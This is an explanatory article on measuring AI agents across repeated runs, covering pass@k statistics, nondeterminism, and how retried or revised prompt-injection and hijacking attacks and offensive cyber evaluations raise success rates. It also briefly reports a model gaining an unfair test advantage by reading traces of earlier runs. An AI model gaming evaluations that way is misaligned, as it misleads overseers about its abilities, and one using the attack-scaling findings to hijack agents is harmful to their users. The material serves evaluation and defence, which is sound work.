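# Reporting the Best of Several Runs in AI Agent Evaluations

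## Why one agent gives different results on the same task

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, sends the model's written instructions to the tools and returns the results, repeating this until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or steps. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers evaluate agents to find out what they can do and how they fail. Some evaluations test for dangers, such as whether an agent can break into a computer network on request or whether an outsider can turn it against its user.

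An evaluation consists of tasks. A task is a single problem with a defined starting point and criterion of success, such as a software fault and a set of tests that the repaired software must pass. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one task. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check the airline's database for a reservation. Anthropic calls a run a "trial"; others call it a "sample", "rollout" or "trajectory".

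The same agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. Evaluators who run it several times therefore have to choose what to report. This choice matters most when success would do harm, because an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once. How much the choice changes the reported result depends on how much the runs differ, and why.

### Sources of variation

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the effects of these draws on a customer-support agent. Given the same customer message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case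 to a human in a third. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which should make every run identical.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a model answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine works from left to right, but 0.1 if it does the subtraction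 first. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The batch size depends on the server's load, which users can't see or control. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks.

Scores can vary as well as wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the worst case, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, and calculating at higher precision removed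 nearly all of the variation.

Engineers can also fix the order of the sums so that batch size no longer affects the answer. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found a larger slowdown, with one request for deterministic treatment cutting an entire batch's output by more than half. It suggested that this is why operators mostly keep the technique for debugging and verification. Serving software has since begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Outside evaluators who use a model through its developer's service still have to accept whichever method the service uses.

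Even if a model always produced the same text from the same input, an agent's runs could still differ, because its tools and their surroundings change too. A web page may change from one hour to the next, or a database may respond too late. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also lists ambiguous task instructions, tool errors and the rules for retrying failed requests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures the effect of one such factor, the computing resources that the evaluator allows each run. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, infrastructure faults caused 5.8% of tasks to fail when the system killed any run that exceeded its specified allocation, and 0.5% when there was no cap. The agent scored 6 points higher without the cap. Much of that gap is a consistent difference in difficulty, because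 a generous allocation permits solutions that a tight one rules out. But a brief spike in memory use can also end one run and not the next. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that scores also varied with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the model's responses, but they did not measure this.

Language models used as graders add some variation of their own. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, had a model grade the same recorded runs three times. The success rate varied between gradings with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 points for complete reruns of the agents. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the two ranges are close enough that some of the apparent inconsistency in agents may come from the grader. A grader that runs fixed tests avoids most of this problem.

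### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of the combined effect of these sources. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 reported problems in real software projects, which an agent must fix so that automated tests pass. The study ran three models (Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and the larger Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, one minimal and one with more features. Each model ran in each scaffold at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developers recommend. Running all 500 tasks ten times in each of these twelve configurations gave 60,000 runs.

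Each pass through the 500 tasks produces one score, the kind most papers publish. Across ten passes with the same configuration, the lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For instance, Qwen3-32B in the fuller scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. An evaluator who made only one pass could have published either figure in good faith.

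Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and in several it increased it. The paper's summary gives the standard deviation as above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six pairings; the full range is 1.0 to 1.8 points. The change of setting could also alter the average score. DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may measure a weaker agent without getting more repeatable results.

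Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes a comparison needs given this noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same probability takes 36 passes per agent.

They also compared runs token by token and found that the first difference typically fell within the first one per cent of the run. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Each token depends on all the text before it, so an early difference can affect the rest of the run. In one task from Django, a web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for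 a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right location and solved the task.

This explanation implies that results should vary more on longer tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect this, but they did not vary task length to test it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, lends the idea some support. Scores differed most between runs on complex tasks that spanned several applications, and least on simple operations within one application.

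### Three ways to summarise repeated runs

The success probability, p, is the probability that a single run succeeds for a fixed agent, task and grader. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as fixed but unknown, so outcomes can vary between runs even though p stays the same. Changing the scaffold, memory limit or grader may change p. If c out of n runs of a task succeed, c/n is an estimate of p.

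The number n is easy to confuse with k, the number of attempts that someone using or attacking the agent is assumed to have. If an evaluator collects ten runs per task to estimate what would happen in five attempts, n is 10 and k is 5.

Three summaries are in common use, each an average over the tasks in an evaluation. The single-run success rate, or pass@1, is the average of p. For k attempts at each task, pass@k is the average probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the average probability that all succeed. The table shows all three for one task with p = 0.3 and k = 5.

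| Summary | Formula for one task | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | p | 0.30 | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| pass@5 | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ | 0.83 | How likely is at least one success in five attempts? |
| pass^5 | p⁵ | 0.002 | How likely are five successes out of five? |

All three values describe the same agent on the same task. Pass@1 is the relevant value for a developer who wants working code on the first request. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer among several is enough, and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the same quality every time. The three values are equal when k is 1 and diverge quickly as k grows.

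The formulas in the table assume that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Careless evaluations can break these assumptions. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Anthropic recommends starting every run from a clean environment.

On real benchmarks, the three measures also differ widely. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the fuller scaffold, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. They estimated the last two by counting over every possible selection of five from the ten recorded runs. The difference between those two is the share of tasks, about 37%, on which five runs would produce both successes and failures. The agent's total score had a standard deviation of just 1.5 points, because a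 lucky run on one task tends to offset an unlucky run on another. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that operate websites, where two passes can end with nearly the same total but disagree about many individual tasks. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that an agent will fail again at a task it has failed once.

### What counts as a success

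Evaluations that bear on risk test either capabilities or safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do for a user, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a server. A safeguard evaluation tests how well an agent or its protections resist attack. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, draws this distinction for misuse in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. In that context, safeguards are the technical measures that developers add to stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions. An attack may also come from a third party, who might plant instructions in a document that the agent will read.

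The same calculation works for both kinds of evaluation, provided the reader knows whether the report counts the attacker's successes or the defence's. Suppose an attack on an agent works with probability 0.3. Over five independent attempts, the attack succeeds at least once with probability 0.83, so the defence holds every time with probability 0.17. A report that counts each successful defence as a pass would list that 0.17 as pass^5. Its pass@5 would be 0.998, but this is only the probability that the defence holds at least once, which is not reassuring. If the report counts the attack's successes instead, pass@k has the same meaning in both kinds of evaluation, and a higher value is worse in both.

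Pass or fail is also a coarse measure of performance on a long task. Many evaluations instead give a graded score, such as the number of steps completed out of ten, so that an agent that almost finishes ranks above one that never gets started. Graded scores vary between runs too. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, a model from Google's Gemini family scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 in three runs, while one from the Qwen family scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The Gemini model's average is 0.30 and its best is 0.70.

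Pass@k and pass^k apply to partial-completion scores only after someone sets a threshold for success. At a threshold of 0.5, the Gemini model passed once in three runs, and at 0.75 it never passed. The right threshold depends on what partial completion is worth. A half-completed reimbursement form may save an employee some time, whereas an intruder who completes eight of the ten steps to a locked database may have gained nothing, or may already have enough to finish the remaining steps by hand.

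## When an attacker can retry until an attempt succeeds

The case for reporting the best of several runs is that attackers can ignore their failed attempts. If they need only one success, the probability that matters to them is pass@k, with k as large as their patience and budget allow.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, reported a simple test of this argument in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It studied hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page so that an agent reading it does something harmful. CAISI chose five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to holding the user's files for ransom. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, rising to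 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. CAISI gives no formula, but its wording implies that an attack counted as successful if any of the 25 attempts worked. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these percentages do not describe current agents.

CAISI restricted its conclusion to "applications where repeated attacks are possible". Several conditions have to hold before repetition works in the attacker's favour:

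- Attempts are cheap compared with the value of a success.
- The target can be reset, so that every attempt starts from the same state.
- The attacker can recognise a success, which is often easy in hacking, where a system either opens or stays shut, and can be harder elsewhere.
- Failures go unpunished.
- The attempts do not all fail for one shared reason.

When all five conditions hold, pass@k at a large k is a fair measure of the threat. Many real targets meet only some of them.

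### What repeated attempts cost

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the attacker stops at the first success. Let E be the expected number of attempts. The attacker always makes a first attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and the expected number of further attempts is then E again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p. An attack that works one time in twenty therefore takes 20 attempts on average, which cost $200 at $10 each.

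Individual attackers may do much better or worse than this average. With p = 0.05, about half would succeed within 14 attempts, and about one in twenty would still not have succeeded after 58. Attackers who give up after a fixed number of attempts spend less on average but succeed proportionally less often, so across many such attackers, total spending divided by total successes would still be c/p.

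A company can now afford to run a search of a thousand attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic used its model to look for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the researchers warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Attributing the full $20,000 to that one flaw would overstate its cost, since the search also produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so p presumably varied a good deal from run to run.

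A better model can reduce the cost per success even if the price of a run stays the same. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If both models made about the same number of attempts at about the same price per attempt, the cost per success fell by a factor of about 90.

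Whether another attempt is worthwhile also depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models this for attacks on image classifiers. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker gains R for a success and loses F for a failure, the expected payoff of an attempt is pR − (1 − p)F − c. The model also includes a fixed initial cost, such as for studying the target. Once the attacker has paid that, another attempt is worthwhile if p exceeds (c + F)/(R + F). Suppose an attempt costs $20 and success brings $10,000. The attack breaks even if it works one time in 500 with no penalty, or about one time in 11 with a penalty of $1,000 per failure. Samsinger and colleagues think the penalty is often close to zero, but they note that a failed attempt may teach the defender how to spot the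 attacker.

### Targets that can be reset

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of target. A non-stateful, or resettable, target returns to its starting condition after each attempt or exists in many identical copies. A program the attacker has downloaded is one example. A stateful target keeps a record of what has happened to it. Examples include a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords and a website that blocks an address after suspicious requests.

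For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues set k to 1, assuming that the attacker gets a single chance. Many real systems allow more. A login page that locks after three failures allows k = 3, so an attack with p = 0.05 would get through 14% of the time. Still, they are right to limit k, because if a target allows fewer than 25 attempts, pass@25 measures a threat that cannot occur against it.

An attacker may get around the limit by practising on a copy. Wei and colleagues include the case of an attacker who studies the target from outside, builds a replica, and uses the real system only once the agent is ready. The OpenBSD search ran entirely on copies, in containers cut off from the internet. Anyone can obtain the code of an open-source system, so an attacker could make a thousand attempts on a copy and then one on a live machine. The machine's owner would see only the last attempt, and no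 lockout would count the others. A company's internal network is much harder to copy accurately, and an attack that works on a rough replica may fail on the original.

When the target is itself an agent, whether each retry starts afresh depends on the target's memory. An agent that starts each session without memory will meet the tenth malicious email in the same state as the first. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) tests agents with and without memory in systems where one AI agent supervises others, measuring how often a subordinate can win the supervisor over. In twelve independent runs per model, the probability of at least one success rose from below 20% for a single attempt to around 65% over twelve for two of the models, Qwen3.8-Flash and Gemini-3.6-Flash. Most of the gain came within the first few retries. In a separate experiment, where the agents kept their memory and did ordinary work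 between attacks, Gemini-3.6-Flash gave way every time within three attacks. The two experiments differ in more than memory, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that a target with memory is safer, since memory may let an attack build on earlier ones as well as let the defender learn from them.

### Failures that end the attack

Repetition is less useful to an attacker whom a failure can expose. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for instance because the defender notices it and shuts the attacker out for good. Let S be the probability that success comes first. The attacker may succeed at once, with probability p. Otherwise the attempt fails but goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back at the start. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which rearranges to:

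S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table applies this to an attack with p = 0.05 and an attacker with unlimited patience.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Probability that success comes first | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

With no risk of detection, an attacker who keeps retrying eventually succeeds. If the chance that a failure ends the campaign equals the chance that an attempt succeeds, the campaign succeeds about half the time. If the defender catches one failure in five, it succeeds about a fifth of the time. Ignoring detection and reporting pass@20 for the same attack would give 64%, about three times too high. The last row is the single-chance case that Wei and colleagues assume for stateful targets, where pass@1 is the correct measure.

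The formula assumes that exclusion is permanent, but a banned attacker may be able to open a new account. If replacing the account and whatever else was lost with it costs L, the average cost of a success becomes (c + (1 − p)dL)/p. With c = $20, p = 0.05 and d = 0.2, a success costs $400 if new accounts are free and $4,200 if each ban costs $1,000. How well account bans deter attackers therefore depends mainly on the cost of a new identity. The formula also keeps d constant, but a monitoring system may become more sensitive after each failure, which would make later attempts worth less than the calculation suggests.

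Evaluators usually set d to zero in capability tests without saying so. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network in which a complete takeover takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts, so AISI says it cannot be sure the model could attack a well-defended system. If p is 0.3, which ten runs establish only roughly, an attacker who can retry without limit is certain to succeed when d is 0, but has a 68% chance when d is 0.2 and a 46% chance when d is 0.5. Even these lower figures are probably too high for a defended network, because active defenders would reduce p as well as raise d. AISI plans to test models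 on networks with monitoring and real-time response, which could help evaluators estimate both p and d.

People targeted by an attack may also become harder to fool. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) considers an attacker who corrupts an AI system's output to mislead the person relying on it. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that people hesitate to use a system after seeing it make a few conspicuous errors. Once they stop listening to it, the attacker can no longer influence them. In the paper's simulations of a series of decisions, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and well-timed attacks had more influence with fewer attempts. This is a position paper with simulated people, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. If the effect is real, p falls with each failure that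 the person notices, and a pass@k calculated from a constant p will be too high. There may be exceptions, because Fan and colleagues note that people under severe time pressure may follow the system without checking it.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

If an agent lacks a skill that a task requires, p for that task is zero or close to it, and retrying achieves nothing. CAISI's hijacking test shows how such tasks affect an average success rate. If all five attacks had had a success probability of 0.57, each would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing 25 times in a row, and the average rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. The actual rate was 80%, so at least one of the attacks must have had a very low success probability. CAISI's results for the individual tasks, which differed widely, support this.

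*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents connected to business software, gave an attacker up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios against each of eight models, and let it revise the attack between attempts. Successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average. That average leaves out every attack that never succeeded, so inverting the formula 1/p to get a p of about 0.6 would be a mistake. Of the 1,720 pairings of model and scenario, 1,017 ended in a success. The first attempt succeeded in about 38% of the pairings, and the second in only about one in six of those that remained. If p were the same for every pairing and every attempt, the second attempt would have worked as often as the first, and the attacker would have succeeded in 91% of the pairings within five attempts, rather than the actual 59%. The success rate fell because the first attempt succeeded in the easy cases, which left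 harder ones for each later attempt.

Averaging p across tasks distorts the expected number of attempts in the same way. Take two tasks, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.01. Their average success probability is 0.255, which suggests about four attempts per success. But the first task takes two attempts on average and the second takes 100, so the mean is 51. The formulas 1/p and c/p hold for a single task, and an evaluator who puts an average p into them will underestimate the cost of breaking into a hard target.

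A shared obstacle can also make a failure hard to interpret. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which focuses on attacks on industrial control systems, because it got stuck on sections involving ordinary office IT. AISI notes that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Further unaided attempts might have stopped at the same place. The model's chances on the later sections could have been quite different if someone had helped it past that point, but rerunning it without help would not measure them.

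### One valuable target or many ordinary ones

Pass@k is the right measure when an attacker wants to break into one particular system, such as a bank's payment system, and needs only one success in k attempts. Other attackers send the same thing to thousands of people and care how many fall for it, not who, so the average success rate matters more to them. With p = 0.05, twenty independent attempts on one target succeed at least once with probability 0.64, while one attempt on each of 1,000 targets produces 50 victims on average. The expected number is still 50 if some targets are weaker than others, provided that p averages 0.05, and if the outcomes are linked, for instance because all the targets use the same agent. Such links make the actual number less predictable, so the attacker might get hardly any victims or several hundred.

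*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. At the lower rate, a thousand attempts of the same quality, each against a different user, would succeed against about five of them. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low rate can matter, because agents in use may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

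CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. This result is little help in comparing the models, because when k is in the thousands, even a very small p makes at least one success likely. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, faced about 12,000 attempts. A model that failed on average only once in 4,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 12,000.

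The share of scenarios that participants broke at least once is more informative. They broke all 37 scored scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 over 12,000 attempts means that about 60 attacks succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, so they were clustered. Some scenarios may have been much harder than others, or participants may have reused whatever had already worked. Participants were free to choose their targets, so the figures are consistent with either explanation.

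The competition's success rates are calculated over all attempts, although participants submitted only about a quarter of them for judging. Dividing by submissions instead would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so most of the attempts they held back were probably failures, and 3.2% is the better estimate of p. The competition also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the whole conversation before the attack and the exact action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single exchange with the agent. They did not study attacks that develop over several exchanges.

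### Attackers who learn from failure

Participants in the competition read the agent's response and changed their attack before trying again, and the organisers removed exact duplicates from the data. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, many did not work reliably a second time, so chance plays a part even in attacks that have worked. For the Claude and GPT models, which were among the most resistant, at least half of the reruns succeeded. For several models, successes also began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective approach that others reused. Independent reruns with a fixed p could not produce this acceleration.

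*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 60,000 times. The organisers then built a test set from the successful attacks. A single attack from this set broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models. The ten were different attacks, selected because they had already worked in the competition, so the success rate rises more steeply from one to ten than it normally would if one attack were rerun.

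CAISI's earlier hijacking study also found that new attacks could raise the success rate more than repetition could. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one set of tasks. CAISI and AISI staff then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held out during development.

Wei and colleagues directly measured the difference between repetition and revision in a capability evaluation where the agent is the attacker's tool. They gave their hypothetical attacker a small, fixed amount of computing and no outside help, whether from a human expert or a stronger model. The agent could learn only from its own attempts, so that any improvement could be traced to the model itself. The attacker could use the computing in advance to improve the agent, or during the attack to run it for longer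 or more often.

The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely available model from 2024. It attempted capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The tasks came from three collections, one of them written for secondary-school students. By default, the researchers ran the agent 12 times per task, with up to 20 rounds of action per run. More runs and more rounds per run both raised the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, with diminishing returns. Extra rounds often didn't help because the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

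Revising the instructions between attempts solved more of the 36 test tasks from the school collection than plain repetition did with the same number of attempts. After each failure, the model reviewed what had gone wrong and rewrote the task description for its next attempt, which added only one extra call to the model. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k based on plain repetition understates the threat, since attackers could easily adopt this simple method.

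They also tried improving the agent before the attack. Training the model for five passes over 33 of its own successful runs improved its results on new tasks at every k they tested. After ten passes, the model did better on the practice tasks with a single attempt but worse with many, because its runs had become more alike. Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions, so a change that makes an agent more dependable may make it less dangerous to a target that allows unlimited retries. Having the model redesign its own working procedure also raised the single-attempt rate, though the results were noisy.

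The main result compares these methods at a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which costs less than $36. Within that budget, the best method raised the success rate on the 36 test tasks by more than 40% relative to a single-attempt baseline of 0.58, to above 0.8. This gain applies to resettable targets, and part of it comes from a change of measure, because the baseline allows one attempt and the improved figure allows several. Against targets that permit one attempt, an attacker can still improve the agent in advance or allow it more rounds within the attempt, but Wei and colleagues note that improving it in advance tends to take a lot of computing. They recommend that evaluators assess the two kinds of target separately, raise the number of attempts and rounds until the results stop improving, and show that they have done so. The gain may be smaller for current agents,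 which start from much higher success rates on tasks like these and so have less room to improve.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a newer paper from the defender's side, tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 hijacking tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of the tasks, depending on the model. An attacker who could revise the attack over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 31% of the tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. Against Sonnet 5, this attacker succeeded on 41% of the tasks that aimed to influence the agent's answer and 8% of those that aimed to change something in an application.

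The revising attacker also had more attempts, so these results combine the effects of revision and repetition. For a given average success rate per attempt, repetition helps most when every task has the same rate, because otherwise some attempts go to tasks that are very unlikely to be broken. At GPT-5.5's average of 0.49%, 64 attempts without revision could have broken at most 27% of the tasks. That average rests on only five successes, but even if the true value were 1.1%, near the top of its 95% confidence interval, the maximum would be about 51%. Revision must therefore account for most of the rise to 65% if the rate is 0.49%, and for some of it even if the rate is 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 5, whose fixed-attack rate was 2.05%, the maximum is 73%. Repetition alone could account for its 31%, so the data don't show how much revision contributed.

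Some evaluators now report a separate measure for such attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines the attack resistance rate after k adaptive attempts as the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeds. Subtracting this rate from 1 gives the attacker's success rate, the counterpart of pass@k. Independent reruns are interchangeable, so an evaluator can estimate pass@5 from any five of ten recorded runs. This method is not valid when each attempt builds on the last, as Wei and colleagues note of their own revision experiment, so the evaluator has to run those attempts in sequence.

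## How the best of several runs is calculated

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now-standard way to estimate pass@k from independent runs. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems with automated tests. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed. This gave only one yes-or-no result per problem, so the estimate depended heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

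### Counting the selections that contain a success

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. To estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts, the evaluator takes all possible selections of k of the n runs and calculates the share that include at least one success.

There are C(n, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A selection contains no success if all k runs come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The estimate for the task is therefore:

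1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

There are 252 ways to select k = 5 runs from n = 10. If one of the ten runs succeeded, 126 of those selections contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. If three runs succeeded, only 21 selections contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. The benchmark's pass@5 is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

When k is 1, the formula gives c/n, the ordinary success rate. When only one run succeeded, it gives k/n, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes the successful one. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI calculated pass@12 from 16 runs for the cyber evaluations in its report on o3 and o4-mini. A task that a model solved once in those 16 runs would have counted as 0.75 of a success.

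The estimate is 1 when fewer than k runs failed, because every selection of k runs must then include a success. With ten runs and k = 5, six successes are enough. If no run succeeded, the estimate is 0 for every k, though Milletarì and Kundu point out that the true success probability may still be above zero.

The estimator is unbiased, which means that if many evaluators repeated the evaluation, their estimates would average out to the true pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Any k runs chosen without regard to their results are k independent attempts, so they include a success with probability exactly pass@k. Each selection therefore gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate, and an average of unbiased estimates is also unbiased. The selections overlap, but this affects only how much the average varies. Walder and Karkhanis also prove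 that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so estimating pass@50 from ten runs requires further assumptions.

For large n the formula involves very large numbers, such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid them by multiplying a series of fractions. In the example with three successes in ten runs, the share of selections without a success is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083. This is the probability of drawing five failures in a row from the ten runs without putting any back.

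### Why the simpler formula gives too low a figure

With three successes in ten runs and k = 5, the counting method gives 0.92. Estimating p as c/n and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ skips the counting but gives a value that is too low, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. The table compares the two methods for the same number of runs and the same k.

| Successes in ten runs | Counting selections | Putting c/n into the formula |
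|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The simpler method is equivalent to putting each run back before drawing the next, so the same run can come up twice. In five draws from ten runs, at least one run repeats about 70% of the time. Drawing a failed run again adds no new chance of success, whereas a real attacker's fifth attempt does.

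A small example shows that counting selections is the right method. Suppose p is 0.5 and an evaluator makes two runs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The probability that neither run succeeds is 0.25, that exactly one succeeds is 0.5, and that both succeed is 0.25. Counting selections gives estimates of 0, 1 and 1 for these three outcomes, with a weighted average of 0.75. The simpler method gives 0, 0.75 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.625.

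The bias comes from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which flattens as p rises. Overestimating p by 0.1 therefore raises the result by less than underestimating it by 0.1 lowers it. Milletarì and Kundu explain the same effect for pass^k, whose curve steepens as p rises, so the simpler method gives too high a figure and makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

More runs reduce the bias but do not remove it. With p = 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41. The simpler method gives 0.30 on average from five runs, 0.35 from ten, 0.38 from 20 and 0.40 from 100. Chen and colleagues still found a gap when n was more than five times k. They warn that a model can appear to improve merely because someone sampled it more often. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the error makes the agent look less dangerous than it is to a target that allows retries.

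### The expected best of several graded scores

For graded scores, the counterpart of pass@k is the expected best of k, which is the highest score in k attempts, averaged over many repetitions. Walder and Karkhanis estimate it by the same method. They take the highest score from every possible selection of k runs and average those scores.

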